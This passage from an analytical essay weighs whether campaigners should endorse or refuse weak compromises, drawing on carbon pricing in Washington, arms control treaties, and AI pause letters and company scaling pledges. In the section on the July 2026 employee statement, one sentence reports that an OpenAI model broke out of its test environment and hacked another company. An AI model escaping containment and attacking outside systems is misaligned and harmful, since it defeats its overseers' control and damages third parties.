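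Polls also misled the Alliance about what it could win by waiting. During the 2018 election, Anderson and colleagues surveyed people across the United States about I-1631. After adjusting for ideology and demographics, they found that support was 20 points lower in Washington, where people had seen two carbon tax campaigns, than in other states. They found no such gap on eleven other environmental policies. A group deciding whether to hold out for a more popular measure should therefore expect its polling lead to shrink once opponents start advertising.

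### The law of 2021

Washington finally priced carbon through its legislature. The Climate Commitment Act capped about 75% of the state's emissions and required companies to hold allowances. At least 35% of the revenue was to benefit heavily polluted communities, according to Washington House Democrats' *House passes Climate Commitment Act to reduce carbon emissions* (2021). The act therefore met the main demands the Alliance had made in 2016. Climate Solutions, which had withheld support from I-732, celebrated the act's passage.

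Front and Centered, a coalition of environmental justice groups that had also opposed I-732, still campaigned against the bill because it saw cap and trade as permission to keep polluting poor neighborhoods. BP supported the bill, as The Urbanist noted. The bill first passed the Senate by 25 votes to 24, according to The Wenatchee World's *Senate passes carbon cap after debate on green energy, transportation* (2021), so any one of those 25 senators could have stopped it by voting no.

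Senator Rebecca Saldaña, who had once led a member group of Front and Centered, was one of the cap's sponsors and sponsored a separate environmental justice bill, the HEAL Act. That bill also became law, and the citizen committees it created were to review how the carbon market operated. Without putting the cap at risk, she got part of what those who refused to endorse it wanted, though this is much easier for a legislator than for an outside group.

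The program began in 2023. I-732 would have taken effect in 2017, so Washington went between five and six more years without a carbon price. The state was emitting about 90 million tons of greenhouse gases a year when the campaign began, so each 1% that I-732 cut from annual emissions would have prevented about 5 million tons over that period. The refusals contributed to these emissions only to the extent that endorsements could have passed the measure, which was unlikely based on the evidence from 2018.

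### Surviving repeal

In 2024 a hedge fund manager, Brian Heywood, paid for a ballot initiative to repeal the act. According to *Washington's Forests and Wildlife Need You to VOTE NO on I-2117* (Swedeen, 2024), the initiative would also have prevented the state from ever pricing carbon again. In May, voters favored repeal by 41% to 31%. By September they opposed it by 46% to 30%, according to Cascade PBS (2024), and in November 62% voted to keep the act.

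The Washington Environmental Council argued in 2016 that a carbon law would need a broad coalition both to pass and to survive repeal. The 2024 result is good evidence for that view. The law's defenders included Microsoft and environmental groups, and by then the program had revenue to spend across the state. So many groups probably would not have defended I-732, which most of them had refused to support and which would have funded none of their projects.

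Another explanation is that campaigns tend to make voters cautious about any change. Advertising turned people against a carbon tax when there was none, and against repeal when there was a carbon price. If this explanation is right, almost any carbon price, even a flawed one, would have had some protection once voters had lived with it for a few years. Australia's price had far less time, and Abbott could abolish it by winning a general election fought on many issues, without asking voters about the price alone.

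### Pivotal votes, waiting and the next opportunity

A group can become pivotal with very little warning. The Greens' votes went from irrelevant to probably decisive because Abbott beat Turnbull by one vote in the Liberal leadership ballot. A safety group that opposes a reporting bill when its support isn't needed should therefore decide early what it would do if the bill came to depend on it. It might say publicly that it wants a better bill but would not let this one fail. Saying so carries little risk while its support isn't needed. It would weaken the group's bargaining power later, but the Greens had little of that in December 2009 anyway.

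In Washington, as with most bills, no single group could decide the outcome. The groups that took a "Do Not Support" position on I-732 kept their credibility with labor and justice organizations, whose help they wanted for the next measure. If I-732 was going to lose anyway, they gave up little by not endorsing it.

Both groups that refused eventually got another chance, but not when or how they expected. The Alliance promised to bring its own policy to the legislature in January 2017, but legislation passed only four years later, after a bill and an initiative had failed. Governor Jay Inslee had been asking for a cap since 2014, and legislators passed one four years after Democrats won control of both chambers, according to Fortune (2024). The Greens waited only until 2011, because an election had left no party with a majority.

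In each case, the arrival of new legislators mattered more than any effect the refusal had on the views of the old ones. A group estimating the chance of a stronger law after a failure should therefore first consider who is likely to hold the deciding votes in the next few legislatures. It should also consider that it may lose other options in the meantime. In 2016, Washington's climate groups could still hope for the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule to cut emissions from power stations. Voters rejected I-732 in the same election that made Donald Trump president, and the rule never took effect.

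## Arms control: test bans, SALT II, landmines and cluster munitions

Australia's Greens and Washington's climate groups didn't get a carbon price until there were new legislators. Arms control campaigners can sometimes succeed faster, because governments that want a strict treaty can sign one among themselves. Such a treaty does little about nuclear weapons, which only a few countries have, so campaigners for nuclear disarmament have usually had to choose between a weak agreement and none.

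### The test ban that left underground testing legal

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air. Scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive element in the fallout, in milk and children's teeth. Groups such as SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, campaigned for an end to all tests. The three governments discussed a total ban for years but couldn't agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell secret underground tests from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. That August the three governments instead signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground.

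SANE supported the treaty, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The heads of the American armed forces had attached conditions to their support, including a vigorous program of underground tests, and President Kennedy accepted them.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded in reducing fallout. A UN scientific committee estimates that the average person's annual radiation dose from bomb tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century, a drop of roughly 95%. Any pause in testing would have produced part of that drop, since the two main powers had just finished an unusually large series of tests, but without the treaty they might well have started another. France and China didn't sign, and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

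The treaty didn't reduce the number of tests. The United States carried out about 330 before it (around 18 a year) and about 700 after it (around 24 a year). The Soviet Union carried out about 220 before and almost 500 after.

Public concern about nuclear war faded quickly. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64% of Americans named it the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. He described the years after 1963 as a move from activism to apathy, and thought the test ban treaty contributed by making the danger seem smaller and putting the tests out of sight. He also blamed the Vietnam War, which drew activists away. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began to shrink after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, before the treaty existed. The treaty therefore probably sped up a decline that had other causes.

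Even if it did, refusing the treaty would probably have been a mistake. The governments had not settled their dispute over inspections, and a total ban would have faced much stronger opposition in the Senate. Campaigners would have given up a large and immediate reduction in fallout for a small chance of a total ban. They could perhaps have done more to prepare for the period after the treaty, when they had lost their most persuasive issue and the weapons laboratories had been promised more tests.

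The treaty could be strengthened by amendment, but any of the three nuclear powers that first signed it could veto a change. Its members held a conference in January 1991 to turn it into a total ban, and the United States made clear that it would veto the amendment. The next year, Congress passed a moratorium on American tests. Its sponsors included Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican.

Governments opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. It can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States, China and India. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing again. The treaty has still had some influence. Between the Indian and Pakistani tests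 of 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea set off a nuclear explosion.

### Three senators and SALT II

In June 1979 President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, a treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It set equal but high ceilings on the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could have 820 land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs. Both could build more of these missiles, because the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 570, according to *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs* (1979), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for disarmament.

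The same newsletter reports that, while the treaty was still being negotiated, Hatfield and two Democrats, George McGovern and William Proxmire, threatened on the Senate floor to withhold their support. They complained that the talks had done little to control offensive weapons. They also opposed the MX, a large new missile that the administration had moved into full development, apparently to win over undecided senators who favored a stronger military. Commitments that might win the three back included cuts in land-based missiles deep enough to make the MX unnecessary.

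Disarmers who prefer a weak treaty to none have trouble making a threat to oppose it believable, but the MX missile made the threat more credible. Other senators were demanding new weapons in return for their votes, so the choice might be between a weak treaty with the MX and no treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT II Agreement Being Denuded of Arms Control Benefits* (1979) reported that Senator Sam Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4% or 5% a year after inflation. Some senators on both sides had begun to suspect that ratification would lead to more weapons than defeat would. For anyone who believed this, no treaty was better than a treaty tied to new weapons.

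Disarmers disagreed about the tactic. Ten prominent sponsors of the Federation of American Scientists wrote to *The New York Times* urging uncritical support for SALT II. They criticized the group's director, Jeremy Stone, for "poor-mouthing" the treaty. Stone told a Senate committee that doves had kept quiet for fear of losing the treaty, though they had far more to complain about than the hawks did.

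### What the senators obtained

McGovern turned his threat into a specific demand. With the Republican John Chafee, he drafted a declaration about the next treaty, SALT III, and told the Senate, "My vote depends on it." The declaration, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), urged the president to seek yearly reductions in the SALT II ceilings and to make exceptional efforts to cut land-based missiles with multiple warheads. It also expressed the conviction that the Senate should reject any SALT III treaty that didn't substantially comply. The Foreign Relations Committee adopted the declaration unanimously on November 1, then approved SALT II by 9 votes to 6.

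The declaration required very little of the administration. It didn't change the text of SALT II, so nobody had to reopen talks with Moscow, and it didn't bind later Senates. Hawks could vote for it because they too said they wanted deep cuts, especially in the Soviet missiles that threatened American ones. Meanwhile, McGovern helped the administration defeat amendments that would have forced a renegotiation.

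Earlier declarations had a mixed record. McGovern himself pointed out that Congress had called for arms reductions after the first SALT agreement, to little effect. But another resolution from that time told negotiators to insist on equal totals for the two countries, and SALT II set them. A non-binding instruction may have some influence if enough senators seem ready to enforce it.

Hatfield did worse, as the Senate voted 77 to 11 on November 9 against his amendment to remove money for the MX, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Proxmire seems to have won no concession. Senators who wanted more weapons got firmer promises. The majority leader, Robert Byrd, backed the treaty after Carter assured him in writing that new missile programs would go ahead, according to *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, a newspaper report from that October.

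### Conservative opposition and Afghanistan

A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone is present, so 34 senators can block it. Early in the campaign, Senator Alan Cranston counted 40 in favor, 10 leaning that way, 20 opposed, 10 likely to oppose and 20 undecided, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. McGovern, Hatfield and Proxmire had real bargaining power at that stage. If they were among the undecided and had all voted no, the opponents would have needed only one more vote to block the treaty.

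They had much less by the end of the year. Edward Rowny, a general who had left the American negotiating team to oppose the treaty, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the treaty had about 55 votes, 12 short of the 67 it needed. Even if he had counted all three senators as opponents, winning them over would have left it nine short.

Rowny wanted the treaty to fail, but in December the Federation of American Scientists still expected the Senate to approve it with small changes. Cockburn and Ridgeway, in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, treat the Armed Services Committee's unanimous vote against ratification as the turning point. The vote was less decisive than "unanimous" suggests, because seven members abstained, but it was still a bad sign.

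The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979, and on January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The invasion ended any chance of approval, but public support had already fallen from 72% in April 1979 to 43% in September, according to NBC and Associated Press polls cited in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982). The three senators' criticism may have contributed to this decline, but conservative groups were running a much larger campaign against the treaty, and Americans increasingly wanted military superiority over the Soviet Union.

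Platt mainly blames the Carter administration for poor political management. For much of the campaign it presented SALT II as a modest improvement that would lead to a better treaty. In his view, this drew attention to the treaty's flaws and lost senators such as Hatfield, McGovern and Proxmire, who might otherwise have backed it. It also gave opponents an easy reply. In The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979), Senator Jake Garn, the treaty's leading critic, said Americans had once heard that SALT II would fix SALT I and were now hearing that SALT III would fix SALT II.

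Advocates who endorse a weak measure while calling it inadequate risk having opponents repeat their criticism, which nobody did in the nudge experiment. Platt can't show that bolder claims would have saved SALT II, because an administration that called the treaty a triumph would have faced questions about the 820 missiles.

The Senate never ratified SALT II, so its declaration on SALT III never took effect. Even so, the United States stayed within the treaty's numerical limits until November 1986, when it deployed one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. A majority of the Senate then asked President Reagan to return to the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II*.

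### The movement that followed

The American public stayed interested in nuclear weapons after SALT II failed, whereas it had lost interest after the test ban. In December 1979 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Hatfield had suggested a similar moratorium that year, and in 1982 he sponsored a freeze resolution in the Senate with Edward Kennedy. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner describes a New York rally of nearly a million people in June 1982 and referendum victories in nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze that year. Support for a freeze averaged 72% across five polls in 1983.

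The contrast with 1963 fits the idea that a partial victory weakens a movement and a defeat keeps it going. But the freeze campaign also had Reagan to oppose, and the campaigners of 1963 had no comparable opponent. He took office in 1981, began a large nuclear buildup, and had officials who talked about winning a nuclear war. He might have frightened just as many people if the Senate had ratified SALT II.

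No government adopted the freeze. Wittner argues that it still succeeded, because public pressure led Reagan to change first his language and then his policy, and because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas of Western peace groups. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987 and to make large cuts in long-range weapons in 1991. Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet Union's economic troubles may have contributed more to these agreements than American protests did. In any case, the three senators could not have counted on such events in 1979.

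### Landmines and the road to Ottawa

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition founded in 1992, wanted a total ban on antipersonnel mines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, lets governments add protocols on particular weapons, but it works by consensus, so in practice any member can block a new one. In May 1996 its members chose a weaker measure than a ban and strengthened an existing protocol. Mines now had to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Governments could take up to nine years to comply with some of the rules.

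The campaign denounced the result as far too weak. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Supporters negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so a single government could no longer block it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and more time to comply. When the others refused, the United States withdrew from the talks. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty.

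The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members nevertheless destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and during the treaty's first two decades the United States almost entirely stopped using antipersonnel mines. It had other reasons to stop, but the treaty made using them more embarrassing.

The campaigners criticized the 1996 protocol but did not stop governments from adopting it, and it went on to bind all five of those absent powers. Withholding endorsement therefore did almost no harm, and it kept attention on a total ban while the protocol still improved the rules for everyone else.

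### The cluster munitions protocol of 2011

A cluster munition scatters many small bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. After Israel used them extensively in Lebanon in 2006, 26 countries proposed that CCW members negotiate binding rules, but the proposal failed. Norway then started separate talks. The United States responded in 2007 by dropping its opposition to negotiating within the CCW, as Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* explains. The ban's supporters had changed the US position just by starting to negotiate elsewhere, even though the United States has never joined the ban.

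In 2008, the separate talks produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans nearly all of these weapons. The CCW talks continued, and by November 2011 members had a draft protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have stayed legal if no more than 1% failed to explode or they had a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, according to the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) (2011).

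The Cluster Munition Coalition, which had campaigned for the 2008 ban, asked governments to reject the draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions. Its representative called the chair's revisions "minimal and marginal" (Goose 2011, *Statement on Chair's First Revised Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*). Human Rights Watch (2011) urged governments to show that there was no consensus and to focus on getting more countries to join the ban. The coalition had no vote, but any government that agreed with it could block the protocol.

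On the last afternoon, Costa Rica objected to the text on behalf of 50 countries. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) reports that the president of the conference then asked whether any member opposed it. Honduras replied that 50 countries had just done so, and Nigeria's delegate remarked that the question could sound like a challenge to anyone willing to oppose the United States. Under the rules, one objection would have been enough to block the text, but refusing together made it harder to pressure any single country.

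Britain had joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions but had earlier shown some support for the protocol. It stayed silent during the official sessions. Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol* interpreted this silence as support for the ban. But a silent member does not block a proposal in a forum that works by consensus, so Britain left the decision to others.

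### Whether the protocol would have legitimized the weapons

Opponents argued that the protocol would make banned weapons respectable again. The 2008 convention did not bind countries outside it, so it could influence them only through stigma. A government under pressure to join could have signed the protocol instead and claimed to meet an international standard. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross said the draft was "going back on standards already set", according to the Arms Control Association's *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*.

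France, a member of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, disagreed. Its delegate argued that a limit on emissions doesn't endorse pollution up to that limit, and that opponents of the protocol must have little faith in the convention if they thought a protocol could weaken it.

The landmine case partly supports France's position, since a weak protocol and a growing stigma against landmines coexisted for years. But governments adopted that protocol before the ban, when it raised the standard for everyone. In 2011 many of the governments at the conference had already accepted a higher standard, and writing a lower one into law might have been interpreted differently.

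A few hours before the conference ended, the United States tried to meet the objection by offering to delete passages that seemed to authorize the use of cluster munitions. Costa Rica answered that the new text would not regulate use at all and would still permit production. Only a ban would have met both of the opponents' complaints, because any rule about how to use a weapon implies that someone may use it.

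Many of the 50 were willing to accept some kind of protocol. Ireland wasn't among them, but its government told parliament that it saw value in binding countries that would not join the ban, provided the text was compatible with the ban (Oireachtas (2012)). Austria, Mexico and Norway had offered a compromise text that August. Denmark, one of the 50, said that abandoning the effort would be in nobody's interests.

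### What the refusal gave up

The strongest case against the refusal comes from the countries the protocol would have bound. India's delegate said it would have applied to the producers and owners of more than 85% of the world's cluster munitions. Ukraine's delegate said it would have prohibited over 60% of the country's 700,000 tons of cluster munitions. According to the Arms Control Association, the head of the American delegation said the 1980 cutoff would cover more than 2 million American weapons. France estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many weapons as the 2008 ban alone.

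These figures overstate the loss. Weapons made before 1980 were already over 30 years old, and Ecuador's delegate complained that governments were taking credit for destroying obsolete stock they planned to scrap anyway. He also asked how many millions of newer weapons the text would allow. Some governments might never have ratified the protocol, and others might have interpreted its exceptions broadly.

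Later events strengthen the objection, though. In 2011, US policy was that after 2018 the military would no longer use cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%. The Pentagon dropped that policy in 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells that it said had failure rates of up to 2.35%. Argentina had warned the conference against leaving the matter to national policies, which could differ between countries. A binding protocol might have been harder to abandon, but whether it would have barred those shells depends on how its exceptions applied to them.

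France's delegate described the decision to refuse the protocol as a gamble that stigma alone would restrain the major users. Stigma did not restrain Russia or Ukraine, which have both used cluster munitions in their war, and nobody can tell whether the protocol would have. Countries already in the ban had given up the weapons, so refusing the protocol did them no direct harm. Any harm would have fallen on civilians in wars fought by countries outside the ban.

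### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbors withdrew from treaties banning landmines or cluster munitions. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five argued that the treaty kept them from defending themselves with mines that Russia could use against them. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

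| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong treaty | Ottawa Treaty, 1997 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
| Weaker protocol | Adopted in 1996 despite campaigners' criticism | Blocked in 2011 |
| Rules left for a country that quits the strong treaty | The 1996 protocol | General laws of war and a duty to help clear unexploded weapons |

The two refusals left different rules in place for countries that later withdrew from the bans. The five countries that left the Ottawa Treaty still have to follow the 1996 protocol, so any mines they lay must be detectable and many must deactivate themselves. Lithuania has no comparable limits on cluster munitions. In 2011 supporters of the cluster munitions ban compared the proposed protocol with a convention they expected to grow, and paid less attention to what would apply if members left.

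Most members of both treaties have stayed, and the departures don't show that campaigners should have settled for weaker rules in the 1990s. Without the Ottawa Treaty, Finland and Poland might have used mines more freely for decades. But a ban that the most likely aggressor hasn't joined is hardest to maintain when its members feel threatened.

### When another venue helps

Landmine campaigners could refuse a weaker treaty because a strict one was useful even without the great powers. Dozens of the countries that joined had mines in stockpiles or in the ground, so their compliance saved lives. The campaigners also moved to a forum where opponents had no veto. McGovern, Hatfield and Proxmire had neither advantage, because missile cuts required an agreement between Washington and Moscow, and that agreement needed the Senate's approval.

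Countries without leading AI developers could sign a treaty with binding limits now, but few dangerous systems would be built there anyway. The treaty would matter mainly if its members controlled something developers need, such as chips, data centers or large markets. Otherwise, a safety group that rejected a weak agreement between the United States and China would be in a position closer to McGovern's than to the landmine campaigners'.

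## AI open letters and company safety commitments

An open letter is easier to refuse than a treaty because one missing signature almost never changes the outcome. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Companies would use the time to write shared safety rules, overseen by outside auditors. The Institute also asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies wouldn't pause voluntarily. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

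### Yudkowsky's refusal

Eliezer Yudkowsky respected the people who signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he thought a pause would be better than none. However, he wrote in TIME that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He would have backed the pause as part of a plan that would let humanity survive, but he didn't know of one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Within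 two days, he explained that he meant conventional strikes on a country that might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the opposite choice. According to Mowshowitz (2023), in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Soares agreed more with the TIME article than with the letter, but signed the letter as a step in the right direction. Signing didn't commit him to the milder position, and in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book arguing for a worldwide halt.

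No major company paused. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so even a company that complied might have changed little. Mowshowitz had expected the direct effect to be small. He supported the letter because he thought companies that had coordinated over something minor would find it easier to coordinate over something important.

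Yudkowsky's stronger demand wasn't met either, but it got attention. The day after his article appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than the institute's earlier letter was. By 2026 a few members of Congress had also proposed a ban.

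The refusal probably deserves little credit for this. Soares's example suggests that Yudkowsky could have signed and still published the same article, although "I refused to sign" probably made a better story for an editor that week. The letter had already put the idea of stopping into the news. AI systems also improved enormously over the next three years, which would have made more people want to stop regardless of who had signed what in 2023. The refusal also did very little harm, since the letter had tens of thousands of other signatories.

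### Company pledges and the people who backed them

Later in 2023 the companies offered a half measure of their own, the responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The policy sets out the safeguards required at each level of danger. If a model reaches a level before its safeguards are ready, the company has to stop training or releasing the model until they are. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

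Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy, supported these policies while saying that the world should ideally pause. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.) He thought the policies could win support from people who would never back a pause, because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen if a test shows that it has. The policies would also make companies prepare for a later stop, and regulators could copy the parts that worked. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and argued that the policies were a better kind of pause, because they named the conditions for stopping and starting again.

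Critics thought the pledges would replace regulation. Leahy and Gabe objected that promoters had contrasted the pledges with a moratorium. Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, complained that the company chose the tests and thresholds and never said how much risk it considered acceptable. Airlines and nuclear plants are not allowed to do this. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues on voluntary industry programs give some support to the worry that pledges would replace regulation.

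Both sides could accept that a pledge was better than no pledge. They disagreed about whether a company would stop when its own policy required it to, and about whether legislators would treat the pledges as a draft of the law or as a reason not to write one.

### How the pledges fared

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds.

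The policies changed some company behavior. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter security and new filters against weapons questions because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability level at which its policy required them. But the safeguards were ready in time, so the release didn't test whether the company would accept a delay.

Companies later weakened their promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt training whenever its safety measures fell behind. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and to delay development only if it believed that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its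 chief science officer, said that it made little sense for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors kept going. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change.

The critics were therefore right to doubt the promise to stop. In Schelling's terms, the companies had never bound themselves. Breaking the pledge would embarrass them, but they could avoid that by rewriting it first, and competition gave them a strong reason to.

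The evidence on regulation is less favorable to the critics. California later required large developers to publish safety policies and follow them, so legislators did use the pledges as a draft. The industry's draft may also have limited what they asked for, but nobody knows what they would have written without it. Karnofsky's support probably didn't matter much to any of this, because Anthropic had already published its policy when he wrote and would hardly have withdrawn it if he had kept quiet.

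### The narrow request of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They believed their employers might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might then need to buy time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody could slow them all at once. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

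A statement asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signers from AI staff on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One reader estimated from LinkedIn figures that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The share among senior people was much higher. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

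Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the wording for this breadth and points to three choices:

- The drafters asked for preparation and left open whether anyone should act on it.
- They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "stop".
- They didn't spell out how bad the danger might be.

The signers' comments support his view. One OpenAI employee who signed was "not in favor of stopping" and wanted a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Another, Leo Gao, wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to slow down to survive. A third, Micah Carroll, thought an indefinite ban might become urgent. The three would probably not have all signed any one statement about a pause.

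A comparison with 2023 supports the same conclusion. A few company researchers, such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, signed that year's letter calling for an immediate pause, but Amodei did not. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the technology had also changed. About a week before the 2026 statement appeared, the public learned that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Some people who signed in July 2026 might by then have signed a stronger text, but nobody offered them one.

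News coverage also ignored the text's careful wording. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, said that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Mowshowitz noticed that opponents ignored the wording too. Employees who signed because they weren't calling for a slowdown were reported as calling for one, which was a fairly good result for campaigners who wanted a slowdown. A moderate text can therefore attract more signers without looking moderate to the public.

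### Responses from people who wanted more

Most of the prominent people who wanted a stronger statement welcomed this one. Mowshowitz endorsed it, said he would go somewhat farther, and argued that no stronger text could have kept so many important names. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had published probabilities for how governments and companies would handle advanced AI, and he made them more hopeful largely because of the statement.

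Soares went through the statement clause by clause. It opened with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this wasn't guaranteed. Soares thought this a strange way to describe experts disagreeing about whether the chance of destroying civilization was nearer 2% or 90%, and remarked that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, they would close it. He also disliked the phrase "emerging risks", because readers would think of hacking incidents like the recent one, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. He would have said that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control, and pointed out that "may" already allowed for anyone who was unsure. He was still glad the statement existed and thanked its organizers.

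Mowshowitz preferred that sentence to the original, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. He also agreed that "emerging risks" was ambiguous and believed the drafters had intended this.

That ambiguity complicates the honesty argument for refusing to sign, since people with almost any view can sign a vague statement without asserting anything false. But readers then learn less about what the signers believe. The website partly made up for this by publishing 76 personal comments, in which people like Gao could be as blunt as they wanted. An advocate uneasy about a mild joint text can often add a blunter comment of their own.

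*Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) was a much less friendly response. Several of the same executives had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. In the author's view, they had done almost nothing to slow down since then, and they released still more capable models after agreeing on the need to pace the frontier. The author concludes that people should ignore whatever AI companies say about risk.

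The record of the scaling policies makes this suspicion reasonable. But the employees had said openly that no company would slow down alone, which is why they turned to the government. Continued releases therefore don't show that they were insincere. Two readers who commented on Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether the government would listen. One thought employee letters worked only on management, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated, and compared this one to the physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. The other, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, found such letters very useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves and want political cover before they act.

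### Amodei's proposals and Lifland's reply

Amodei went further in September 2026, writing that companies had to slow the pace at which they improved their models, and on November 30 he proposed legislation. The first reason he gave was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer. The narrow statement he had signed may also have been a stepping stone, since he reached his stronger position within four months of it, but he did not give it as a reason.

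Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He commended Amodei for setting out his views and supported the proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. He also agreed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, though he expected the decisions to be contentious.

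Lifland's favorite proposal was a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help build the next one. Amodei had said he would try a 14-day version, and one pretraining run, the long first stage of training, was also to be delayed by six weeks. Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much time each would gain.

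| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

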